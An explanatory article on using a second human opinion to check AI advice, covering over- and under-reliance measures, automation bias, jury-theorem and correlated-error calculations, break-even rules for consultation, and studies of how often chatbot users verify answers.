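# Consulting another person as a check on AI advice

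## AI advice, automation bias and the forms of second opinion

People who get advice from an AI sometimes ask another person before acting on it, and some institutions require them to. The *decision-maker* is the person who receives the AI advice and makes the final choice. A *second opinion* is a judgement on the same question from someone other than the decision-maker or the AI that gave the first advice. Research on whether second opinions improve decisions draws on older work on how people use automated aids and how they use advice from each other.

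An office worker drafting a sales plan for South America asks a chatbot whether more than two thirds of the continent's people live in Brazil. The chatbot says yes, with no hint of doubt, and supports its answer with a paragraph of population figures. The answer is wrong. The chatbot's own figures put about 213 million people in Brazil and about 430 million in South America, so Brazil has roughly half the population. A colleague at the next desk could look at the question before the plan goes out this afternoon.

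The worker is invented, but the chatbot's answer comes from an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), for which researchers asked ChatGPT-4o to justify the wrong answer. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves in this way. Participants who read one of these still gave the chatbot's answer as their own 69.7% of the time.

### Measuring reliance

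*Over-reliance* means following wrong AI advice, measured as the share of wrong recommendations that the decision-maker follows. *Under-reliance* means rejecting correct AI advice, measured as the share of correct recommendations rejected. *Decision accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are correct, whatever the AI recommended.

Suppose a decision-maker faces 20 yes-or-no questions and the AI is right on 15 of them. In this invented set the decision-maker responds as follows:

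| | AI right (15) | AI wrong (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI | 12 | 3 |
| Rejects the AI | 3 | 2 |

The decision-maker follows 3 of the 5 wrong recommendations, so over-reliance is 60%, and rejects 3 of the 15 right ones, so under-reliance is 20%. The decision-maker is correct on the 12 right recommendations followed and the 2 wrong ones rejected, so decision accuracy is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Following the AI every time would have given 75%, because the decision-maker rejected more right recommendations than wrong ones.

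For yes-or-no questions the three measures fit together in one formula. If the AI is right with frequency *p*, over-reliance is *O* and under-reliance is *U*, then

accuracy = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*).

With *p* at 0.75, one extra percentage point of under-reliance cancels the benefit of three points less over-reliance. A colleague who merely makes the decision-maker warier of everything can therefore reduce over-reliance and lower accuracy at the same time. (Where a question has more than two possible answers, accuracy comes out lower than the formula gives, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may go on to pick another wrong one.)

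Many experiments report only part of this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, of which 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance. Measuring over-reliance alone cannot distinguish people who judge advice well from people who distrust all of it. Trust questionnaires do not fill the gap, because they measure an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes this distinction from human factors research.

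Before the main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, the researchers watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. In this small sample, people accepted wrong answers far more often than they rejected right ones. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people accepted it in 9, an over-reliance rate of 69%. It was right in 34 cases, and people rejected it in one, an under-reliance rate of 3%.

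### First judgement, advice, final judgement

These measures don't show whether the advice changed anything. The office worker may have believed the two-thirds figure before opening the chatbot, and would then have made the same mistake without it. Psychologists separate agreement from influence with the *judge-advisor experiment*. A participant, the judge, first answers a question alone. The judge then sees an advisor's answer and gives a final one, which may repeat the first answer, match the advice or fall between the two. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this kind of sequence, with an AI as the advisor.

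Recording the first judgement allows finer measures. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the judge keeps a correct first answer when the AI is wrong. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the judge switches from a wrong first answer when the AI is right. For numerical estimates, the *weight of advice* is the distance the judge moves divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. If the worker first puts Brazil's share at 60%, the colleague suggests 50% and the worker settles on 57%, the weight of advice is 3/10, or 0.3.

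Experiments with human advisors commonly give averages near that figure. Two equally well-informed people with independent errors would be more accurate on average if they weighted both opinions equally, at 0.5. Ilan Yaniv found in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004) that judges gave their own opinion more weight than the advisor's, and discounted advice more the further it was from their first answer. The advice still made them more accurate, but by less than it could have. A common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own view but see only the other person's conclusion.

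Chatbot users can appear to overweight advice rather than their own view. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave people difficult multiple-choice questions with a language model's answer and explanation. The participants chose the model's answer in 82% of their responses, although the models were right only about half the time. The most likely explanation for the difference is that people can overweight their own view only if they have one. Most of these participants lacked the knowledge to answer alone, and none had to commit to a first answer before seeing the model's.

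By the time the office worker consults the colleague, the worker may already have adopted the chatbot's answer as their own first judgement. They would then give the colleague's dissent less weight than their own view, as people usually do with advice. This is a conjecture from two separate findings, but it is a reason to care about the order in which the worker hears the opinions.

### Automation bias and what fluent text adds

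*Automation bias* is using an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is following a wrong automated recommendation, as when the worker writes "two thirds" into the plan. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, if the worker asks the chatbot to check the finished plan and it lists four mistakes, the worker may never look for a fifth. The measure of over-reliance above counts only commission errors. To count omission errors, researchers have to plant a problem that the aid misses, as they did with pilots in flight simulators.

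Older aids typically gave an alarm, a flag or a number, within one field. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, writes that language models add fluent explanations, which make the advice more credible, and keep the same voice across every subject, including subjects in which the user has no established way of checking the advice. Correct and invented answers can also be equally fluent, confident and coherent (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*), so the style of an answer is little help in judging whether it is correct.

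AI advice can also lose its caution when someone asks for guidance they intend to act on. Okumura gave four recent models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data could not show that one caused the other. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, the models avoided making a causal claim in 91.7% to 100% of trials. When it asked for practical advice on the same figures, they did so in only 6.7% to 18.3%. A single follow-up request to reconsider the causal relationship restored the caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases. This suggests that one follow-up question to the same chatbot can recover a warning that the first answer left out, but the experiment had no human readers, so it does not show how many people would have acted on the bolder answers.

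### Explanations, confident wording and length

In the main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 participants in the United States each answered eight factual questions with help from a supposed chatbot that was right on four. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. The table gives the share of participants whose final answer matched the chatbot's.

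| Chatbot's response | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The last column shows over-reliance. It is high in good part because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, and wrong answers to these tended to look more plausible than right ones. The differences between rows are more informative. An explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost 5. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

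Explanations also made participants less likely to write down a follow-up question for the chatbot. After a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% did so when there was no explanation, compared with 27.6% when there was one. Explanations may plausibly also discourage people from asking each other, but the experiment did not test this because participants had no colleague to consult.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used harder material. High-school graduates judged four right and four wrong answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which few of them could have solved. One group of 25 saw only the answer. Other groups also saw the model's raw reasoning, a summary of it, a one-sided justification, or arguments both for and against. The paper describes reasoning traces and justifications as persuasive without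 being informative, but its figures are milder than that. Acceptance of wrong answers works out at about 53% with no explanation, 55% with the raw reasoning and 58% with the one-sided justification, while acceptance of right answers rose from 61% to about 75% with either. Arguments for and against lowered acceptance of wrong answers to about 47%. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, gaps of five or six points could easily be chance. The for-and-against format is promising and resembles what a disagreeing colleague would supply, but a group of 25 is too small to show that it works.

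Easy access to evidence may matter more than the kind of explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess eight claims using an AI fact-checker, with the underlying documents one click away on the same screen. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Showing them a justification, an account of the AI's uncertainty or no explanation made no significant difference. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim. The 36% is not strictly comparable with the figures above, because the alternative to using the verdict was to "do more research", which is easier to choose than a rival answer. However, the setup is more realistic than most for studying how people decide whether to check before acting.

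Confident wording reduces readers' scrutiny of AI advice more than it changes their stated trust. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI judgement about a moral scenario, along with its reasoning. The researchers had planted errors in many of the texts and varied the tone by changing only words such as "might" or "definitely". Across flawed and sound texts combined, readers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system barely changed, so asking only about trust would have missed the effect.

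Hedging should make people check AI advice more carefully, but its effect depends on which answers are hedged. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 210 people to judge recorded moves in a puzzle where a person described a piece and an AI picked one out of sight. With the AI's ordinary messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong moves and could not tell right from wrong better than chance. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, and an expression of doubt on the moves they knew to be wrong, acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36% while acceptance of right ones stayed at 74%. Working systems do not know which of their moves are wrong, and when the doubt followed the model's own uncertainty instead, which tracked its errors only weakly, people deferred to the hedges without deciding any better. Blanket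 warnings do not do much either. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change medical students' use of its diagnostic advice.

The evidence on length is thinner. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the study used older models and, for this comparison, measured belief rather than reliance. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that readers caught 25% of wrong answers when the text was short, 54% when it was medium and 31% when it was long. The study had only 24 participants and seven wrong answers, and each length group contained different questions, so the peak at medium length may just reflect two or three easier questions. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), length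 did not predict how persuasive answers were, but longer answers were also more personally tailored, so the effects of length and tailoring cannot be separated.

### Four forms of consultation

Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the measures that have improved reliance on AI in experiments. The term covers quite different arrangements, however, and the findings on fluent text apply more to some than to others. This depends on what the other person has seen before judging and whether anyone has actually asked them a question.

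The worker could ask the colleague only, "What share of South Americans live in Brazil?" The reply would be an *independent opinion*, one formed without seeing the AI's answer or the decision-maker's. The chatbot's prose cannot sway a colleague who has not read it, and someone who starts from the bare question may also think of something the chatbot left out. However, the colleague has to do the work afresh. If the colleague instead types the question into the same chatbot, the two answers will have *correlated errors*, meaning mistakes that tend to fall on the same cases, and their agreement will be weaker evidence that they are right.

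Probably more often, the worker hands over the draft and asks whether it looks right. This is an *informed review*, a check by someone who sees the AI's answer, or work built on it, before judging. It takes less work and can catch faults that only the text reveals, such as a mismatch between 213 million and 430 million. But the reviewer is reading the same fluent paragraph the worker read. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, readers noticed 69% of planted contradictions but only 39% of places where the reasoning skipped a necessary step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of texts that had none, and such false alarms from a reviewer would add to under-reliance. An informed review should therefore catch errors in the text more reliably than omissions.

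In a *joint discussion*, the two people talk over the answer before the decision-maker chooses. Advice usually gives the decision-maker a conclusion without the reasons for it, and discussion partly fixes this by letting the two exchange reasons. But they can also persuade each other to accept the chatbot's answer, particularly if both have read it beforehand, or let the more confident speaker decide.

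*Two people monitoring the same system* need not consult each other. Suppose the worker and the colleague both receive the chatbot's weekly market summary, and either may raise an objection. Each may read less carefully because the other is reading too, which reduces the benefit of having two readers. Psychologists call this *social loafing*, making less effort at a task because others share responsibility for it. Omission errors are a particular worry, since it can look like confirmation when the system flags nothing and the other person raises no objection.

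The same colleague can supply both an independent opinion and an informed review if they give their own figure before reading the chatbot's paragraph. Once they have read it, they can supply only the review.

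## When a second opinion should help, worked out in numbers

Suppose the office worker puts 100 yes-or-no questions to both a chatbot and the colleague at the next desk. The chatbot gets 90 right. The colleague, who answers without seeing the chatbot's answers, gets 70 right. The colleague's answers are still informative, even though the chatbot is the better adviser, because the chatbot is wrong more often when the two disagree than when they agree.

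### What agreement and disagreement show

Call the AI's accuracy *a* and the colleague's *p*, so that *a* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.7. (In the formula for decision accuracy above, *p* stood for the AI's accuracy.) Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that the colleague is as likely to be right on questions the AI gets wrong as on questions it gets right. The 100 questions then divide like this:

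| | Colleague right | Colleague wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 63 | 27 |
| AI wrong | 7 | 3 |

On a yes-or-no question the two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 66 times. The AI is right in 63 of those cases, or 95%. They disagree 34 times, and the AI is right in 27 of those, or 79%. In general, the probability that the AI is right is

after agreement: *ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*))

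after disagreement: *a*(1 − *p*) / (*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *a*)).

When the colleague disagrees, the chance that the AI is wrong therefore rises from 10% to about 21%. That is a good reason to look further, but not to adopt the colleague's answer. A worker who did so in every dispute would finish with 70 right answers instead of 90.

The colleague's answer also does nothing for accuracy if the worker follows the AI regardless, so any gain depends on how the worker settles the disputes. Looking up all 34 in a reliable source would bring the total to 97 right answers, leaving only the three errors that both advisers made. This takes about five look-ups for each error caught. A less reliable check improves on following the AI only if it settles more than 27 of the 34 disputes correctly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reaches the equivalent condition for systems that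 send some cases to a human. Such a system beats the AI alone only if it sends the human more cases where only the human is right than cases where only the AI is right.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. The AI's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and the colleague's are 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. Agreement multiplies the AI's odds by the colleague's, giving 21 to 1, and dissent divides them, giving about 3.9 to 1. A single dissenter justifies rejecting the AI's answer only if they are more accurate than the AI. If two independent colleagues who are each right 70% of the time dissent, the AI would still be right 62% of the time. A third would lower that to 41%, so it takes three to justify a reversal.

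Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the general rule that if the advisers are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate method is a weighted vote in which an adviser with accuracy *p* gets a weight proportional to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In a group of three people with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the third outweighs the other two together, so the group does best by always following that person. If the first person's accuracy rises to 65%, a simple majority vote becomes best.

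The calculation should use each adviser's accuracy on the question at hand. A colleague who is right 70% of the time in general might be right 98% of the time about Brazil because they have lived there. When that colleague contradicts a 90%-accurate chatbot about Brazil, the chatbot has only a 16% chance of being right, and the worker should switch to the colleague's answer.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and the independence condition

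The mathematics of pooling fallible opinions goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns an odd number of voters choosing between two answers. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, then adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches certainty. Three people who are each right 70% of the time give a majority that is right 78% of the time, and eleven give 92%. If the voters are worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate.

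Good advisers often disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers stand on each side in about 61%. A split therefore doesn't mean that consultation has failed, although a close one should lower confidence. With 14 advisers at 70%, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. In the example of the worker and the colleague, the colleague would likewise contradict the chatbot on a third of all questions, so a worker who counted every disagreement against the chatbot would trust it far too little.

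Two people's judgments may not be independent even if they have never spoken, because something else can influence both of them and lead them to the same mistakes. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even noise or heat in the room among these common causes.

Differences in difficulty between questions have the same effect. Suppose half of the 100 questions are easy and half are hard. The chatbot is right on 99% of the easy questions and the colleague on 90%. On the hard questions, the chatbot is right on 81% and the colleague on 50%. Their overall accuracies are still 90% and 70%, and their errors are independent within each half. But over the whole set, the colleague contradicts only 52% of the chatbot's errors, down from 70%, because most of those errors are on questions that the colleague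 also finds hard. When the two agree, the chatbot is now right 93% of the time.

Dependence can also help. If the colleague were right in all ten cases where the chatbot was wrong, agreement between them would mean the chatbot was right, even if the colleague's overall accuracy were still 70%. Someone with different knowledge can therefore be a better choice than someone with more of the same knowledge.

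*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) provides a test of the independent calculation, with three AI models in place of people. The models judged whether 1,189 events had happened, and each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time and unanimous answers about 99%. The majority vote was actually right 82.9% of the time, and unanimous answers 88.3%. All three models had read the same retrieved documents, so a missing or misleading document could mislead all of them.

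### When the second person copies the AI

A colleague who has already read the chatbot's answer may simply go along with it. Political scientists and statisticians have a model for this, which researchers trace to Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*. Each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. Here the AI is the leader. Let the colleague copy it with probability *c*, and give an independent opinion the rest of the time. The probability that the AI is right after agreement becomes

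*a*(*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*) / [*a*(*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*) + (1 − *a*)(*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))].

With *a* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.7 as before, copying has these effects:

| | Never copies | Copies half the time | Always copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's accuracy | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Questions on which they disagree | 34% | 17% | 0% |
| AI errors that the colleague contradicts | 70% | 35% | 0% |
| AI right after agreement | 95% | 92% | 90% |
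| AI right after disagreement | 79% | 79% | no cases |

If the colleague copies the AI's answer half the time, they contradict half as many of its errors. Their agreement is then weaker evidence that the AI is right, because some of it is copied. But a disagreement is as informative as before, because copying removes justified and mistaken disagreements in the same proportion.

The first row of the table can mislead an employer, because the colleague's own accuracy rises from 70% to 80% while their usefulness as a check falls. To detect this, an employer has to measure the colleague's accuracy separately on cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. In this example, the colleague's accuracy rises from 70% to 85% when the AI is right and falls from 70% to 35% when it is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* recommends measuring both, and notes that the two changes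 can cancel, so that overall accuracy stays the same while the independent information disappears.

Adding more people who copy the AI helps little. Three colleagues who each copy half the time, and who all agree with the AI, together provide slightly less evidence than one independent colleague who agrees. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates copying into ordinary correlations, and by its formula the errors of any two of these colleagues have a correlation of only 0.14. Even with this low correlation, a large group will almost always vote for the AI's error when the AI is wrong, because each colleague then has only a 35% chance of being right. As the group grows, its accuracy therefore approaches 90%, the same as the AI's. For colleagues who are right 70% of the time on their own, Condorcet's guarantee that a large group's majority is almost certainly right holds only if they copy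 less than about 29% of the time.

These calculations assume that the colleague copies the AI at random, but real people may copy mainly when they don't know the answer. Suppose the colleague knows the answer to 40% of the questions and would guess the rest, which also makes them right 70% of the time. If they copy the AI instead of guessing, they contradict only 40% of its errors, but they are right whenever they disagree with it. The worker can then reach 94% accuracy with no further checks by switching to the colleague's answer whenever the colleague disagrees. A reviewer who speaks up only when sure can therefore be more useful than one who gives an independent opinion on everything, as long as they can tell when they don't know the answer. The worker can get part of this benefit by asking the colleague how sure they are.

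### Averaging two numerical estimates

Many questions call for a number instead of a yes or no, and then the natural way to use two opinions is to average them. Suppose the AI and the colleague each forecast next quarter's sales. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and the errors of each have a standard deviation, a measure of their typical size, of *s*. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the variance of the average (the square of its standard deviation) is

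(*s*² + *s*² + 2*rs*²)/4 = *s*²(1 + *r*)/2.

When the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and averaging halves the variance, so the standard deviation falls by 29%. It falls by 13% at *r* = 0.5 and by only about 5% at *r* = 0.8. If each forecaster typically misses by 100 units, their average typically misses by 71 units at *r* = 0 and by 95 at *r* = 0.8.

More advisers add little when their errors are this similar. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. For *J* equally accurate advisers whose errors all correlate at *r*, the equivalent number is *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*r*). At *r* = 0.8, two advisers are worth 1.11 independent ones, ten are worth 1.22, and adding more never raises the total above 1.25.

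Correlations this high occur among human experts. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite earlier studies that found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar calculation for yes-or-no errors, in which a panel of nine AI judges is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

Correlated errors also limit how much less accurate than the AI a colleague can be and still improve the forecast. If the errors are independent, a simple average of the two forecasts beats the AI alone as long as the standard deviation of the colleague's errors is less than 1.73 times the AI's. At *r* = 0.8, the limit falls to 1.11 times. At that correlation, if the colleague's standard deviation is 1.25 times the AI's, the best weight for the colleague's forecast is zero.

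Close agreement between two forecasts is limited reassurance when their errors are correlated. At *r* = 0.8, the typical gap between them is only 0.63*s*, compared with 1.41*s* for independent errors, so they will often be close together and both well off. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found in data from expert panels that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed. Averaging also cannot remove an error that both advisers share in full, as when the colleague and the AI both start from the same outdated sales figure.

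### The break-even rule

Extra information can never hurt someone who combines opinions perfectly, apart from the time, effort or money it takes to get, because they would work out how much the second opinion adds to the first and ignore it if it adds nothing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves this for a person who consults an AI, and concludes that when access to AI makes people's judgements worse, the cause must be the way they use it. For example, they may treat overlapping opinions as if they were separate evidence, a mistake called *correlation neglect*. The same reasoning applies when someone already has the AI's answer and consults a colleague, so the practical question is how consultation changes what people do.

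Suppose that consulting a colleague lowers over-reliance by *x* and raises under-reliance by *y*. By the accuracy formula above, the decision-maker gains (1 − *a*)*x* from errors avoided and loses *ay* from good advice rejected. Consultation improves accuracy only if the gain is larger, that is, if

*a* < *x*/(*x* + *y*).

Suppose consulting another person lowers the error rate by 30 percentage points on questions the AI gets wrong (*x*) and raises it by 10 points on questions the AI gets right (*y*). Although *x* is three times *y*, consultation improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 75% of the time. When the AI is right on 60 questions out of 100, consultation prevents 12 errors and adds 6. When it is right on 90, consultation prevents 3 and adds 9.

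Both quantities are necessary because people who follow the AI at the same overall rate can differ widely in accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and a person who follows it two thirds of the time. That person's accuracy could range from 33% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject.

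The rule also explains why switching to the colleague's answer is a mistake in the first example. Suppose a worker who has always followed the AI starts switching in a fixed share of the cases where the colleague disagrees with it. Over-reliance falls in proportion to *p* and under-reliance rises in proportion to 1 − *p*, so *x*/(*x* + *y*) equals *p*. Whatever that share is, switching helps only if the colleague is more accurate than the AI. If the colleague sometimes copies the AI at random, the threshold stays the same, but the gain or loss is smaller because there are fewer disagreements.

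The break-even point rises from 70% to about 95% if the worker takes each dispute to a source that settles 90% of them correctly, because *x* is then 63 points and *y* is 3. If the AI is 90% accurate, this check would raise the worker's accuracy to 93.6%, but with a 97%-accurate AI the worker would do slightly worse than by following the AI without asking anyone.

Consulting another person therefore requires more care as AI becomes more accurate. At 75% accuracy, a 3-point drop in over-reliance offsets a 1-point rise in under-reliance. The drop needed grows to 9 points at 90% accuracy and 99 points at 99%. There are also fewer errors left to catch. A habit of consulting colleagues that improved decisions with an older model could make them worse with a more accurate one, even if the colleagues are as good as ever.

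One response is to consult selectively. An AI might be right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on an identifiable tenth of its questions. With *x* at 30 points and *y* at 10, consulting on everything lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points, while consulting only on the difficult tenth raises it by 0.6 points. Consulting selectively requires recognising the difficult questions in advance. The model's own expressions of doubt may not be enough for this, since they were only weakly related to its errors in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues.

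A colleague who mostly reassures the decision-maker will have the opposite effect, raising over-reliance and lowering under-reliance. The inequality then reverses, and the consultation helps only if the AI is accurate enough. Such a colleague may help someone who distrusts a good system.

### Unequal costs and the cost of asking

So far every mistake has counted the same. Suppose instead that an AI classifies a mole as harmless. Wrongly accepting that verdict could delay treatment for cancer, while wrongly rejecting it means an unnecessary biopsy. Let *k* be the cost of following wrong advice divided by the cost of rejecting right advice. The break-even rule becomes

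*a* < *kx*/(*kx* + *y*).

With *x* at 30 points and *y* at 10, a *k* of 10 raises the threshold from 75% to about 97%. The threshold applies to the AI's accuracy when it gives this particular verdict, which may be quite different from its average accuracy over all moles.

When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the decision-maker should also respond differently to a dissent. With the AI at 90% and an independent colleague at 70%, the AI is right in 27 disputes for every 7 in which it is wrong. If *k* is above 27/7, or about 3.9, it is better to go with the colleague, even though the AI is probably right. If *k* is above 9, the decision-maker should reject the AI's advice unless someone supports it, and above 21 even the colleague's support is not enough. The colleague's bare yes or no can therefore change the decision only when *k* is between 3.9 and 21. Outside that range, it is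 worth having only if it leads to a further check. Shapley and Grofman similarly argue that when one option is more desirable or more likely to be right beforehand, a group should demand more than a simple majority to choose the other, but each member's weight should stay the same.

Asking also takes time. Consultation is worthwhile only if

(1 − *a*)*x* × (cost of following wrong advice) − *ay* × (cost of rejecting right advice)

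exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose wrong advice costs a firm $5,000 when it follows it, and rejecting right advice costs $500. With *x* and *y* as before and a 90%-accurate AI, consulting saves $150 per decision in errors avoided and loses $45 in good advice rejected. The firm gains as long as the colleague's time, and any further check that follows, costs less than $105. At 95% accuracy the limit drops to $27.50, and at 97% consultation loses money even if it is free. Social loafing could also lower the colleague's accuracy, and with it the value of asking.

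### What the calculation leaves out

Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has more than two possible answers, because two people who independently get it wrong will often choose different wrong answers. Suppose a question has four options and the wrong ones are equally tempting. When the 90%-accurate AI and the 70%-accurate colleague agree, the AI is right 98% of the time, compared with 95% for a yes-or-no question. But wrong options are rarely equally tempting, and two advisers who give the same precise figure may have taken it from the same source.

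A larger omission is that the formulas treat the colleague only as a vote, when colleagues also supply facts and reasons that the worker can check. If the colleague just says "no" to the claim that two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the worker has to weigh that answer against the chatbot's record. But if the colleague says that 213 million is only about half of 430 million, the worker can do the division and drop the claim, and the colleague's 70% record no longer matters. Reasons can also mislead, particularly when the worker can't easily verify them.

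Exchanging reasons also affects how independent people's opinions are. According to *Jury Theorems*, people who deliberate share their sources, so each judges from a wider range of evidence, but their judgements also become more alike. Their agreement afterwards is then weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who judged separately, even if each person is now better informed.

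Finally, the colleague may improve the question. The worker asked about Brazil's share of the population because the sales plan allocates staff by country. A colleague who knows the business might point out that nearly all the firm's customers are hospitals, and that the plan should count hospitals instead. Even if the chatbot had answered the population question correctly, the firm would have sent staff to the wrong places.

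## Whether people ask anyone after an AI has answered

The worker has to ask before a colleague can correct the Brazil figure or point out that the plan should count hospitals. Researchers have counted the web pages that chatbot users open and surveyed users about their checking habits, but neither method shows how often people ask another person about an AI's answer.

### How often people check, and with what

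In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants could send the chatbot more messages, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension logged the web addresses they visited.

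| What participants used | At least once in six questions | On any one question |
|---|---|---|
| More messages to the same chatbot | 40% | 21–24% |
| Another AI source, including AI search summaries | 41% | 18–25% |
| A web page without AI | 68% | 54–56% |
| Any outside source, AI or not | 72% | 62–64% |

Checking varied sharply between people. While 82 participants opened a non-AI page for all six questions, 63 never opened one. The rate of about 55% therefore averages over people who check nearly every answer and people who check none and let the errors through. The chance that an answer gets checked depends heavily on who receives it.

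Everyday checking is probably rarer than this. Every page had a search button, participants knew the extension was logging them, and most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. A page of search results also counted as a non-AI page, so some of the checks may have been only a glance at the results.

Surveys give a similar figure for double-checking in general. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students. About 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, and 11% disagreed. When asked which outputs they always verify, 68% chose facts, 52% numbers and 48% anything for work. "Double-check" may mean searching the web, rereading the answer, asking the chatbot again or phoning a friend.

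Neither study counted how often people checked an AI's answer with another person. Yazan's participants worked alone online, and a browser extension cannot record a question asked in person. Pyae did not ask people what or whom they check with. An experiment can offer a human opinion at the click of a button and count the requests, but clicking involves none of the waiting or awkwardness of interrupting a colleague.

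Asking the same chatbot again takes the least effort but is the least independent check. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who worked on a quiz, a summary and a travel plan with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. Some of the people who let the most errors into their work hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but then accepted the wrong answer. Okumura's follow-up request usually made a model restore its caution, but it named the exact weakness in the advice, and a user who only feels uneasy may not know what to ask.

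Opening web pages did not make Yazan's participants more accurate either, possibly because the researchers chose questions on which websites disagree and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. People who tended to consult a second AI were more accurate. However, they did no better on the questions where they consulted it more than usual, so their accuracy may be due to the kind of people they are rather than to the second AI.

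### Trust and a warm tone

Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open an outside source, especially a web page without AI, and more likely to send the chatbot another message. Pyae, by contrast, found no link between trust and double-checking (correlation 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17).

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so some participants may have reported low trust because they had checked and found the chatbot wrong. Pyae measured trust and checking with one survey item each, which tends to make any relationship between them harder to detect. Excluding five people who gave the same response to every item changed the correlation to −0.12. The survey rules out a strong tendency for trusting users to check less, but there could easily be a modest one. One of Pyae's respondents described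 usually trusting the chatbot and always checking it.

In Yazan's experiment, a warm tone had no detectable effect on how often people opened outside sources. Half of the participants saw answers that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were roughly twice as high as those of the other participants. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people agree more whether or not the answer is right. Overall accuracy did not clearly change. If the result holds up, people may be more likely to side with a friendly chatbot when another source disagrees with it. A colleague's disagreement might also persuade them less, though nobody in this experiment heard from a colleague.

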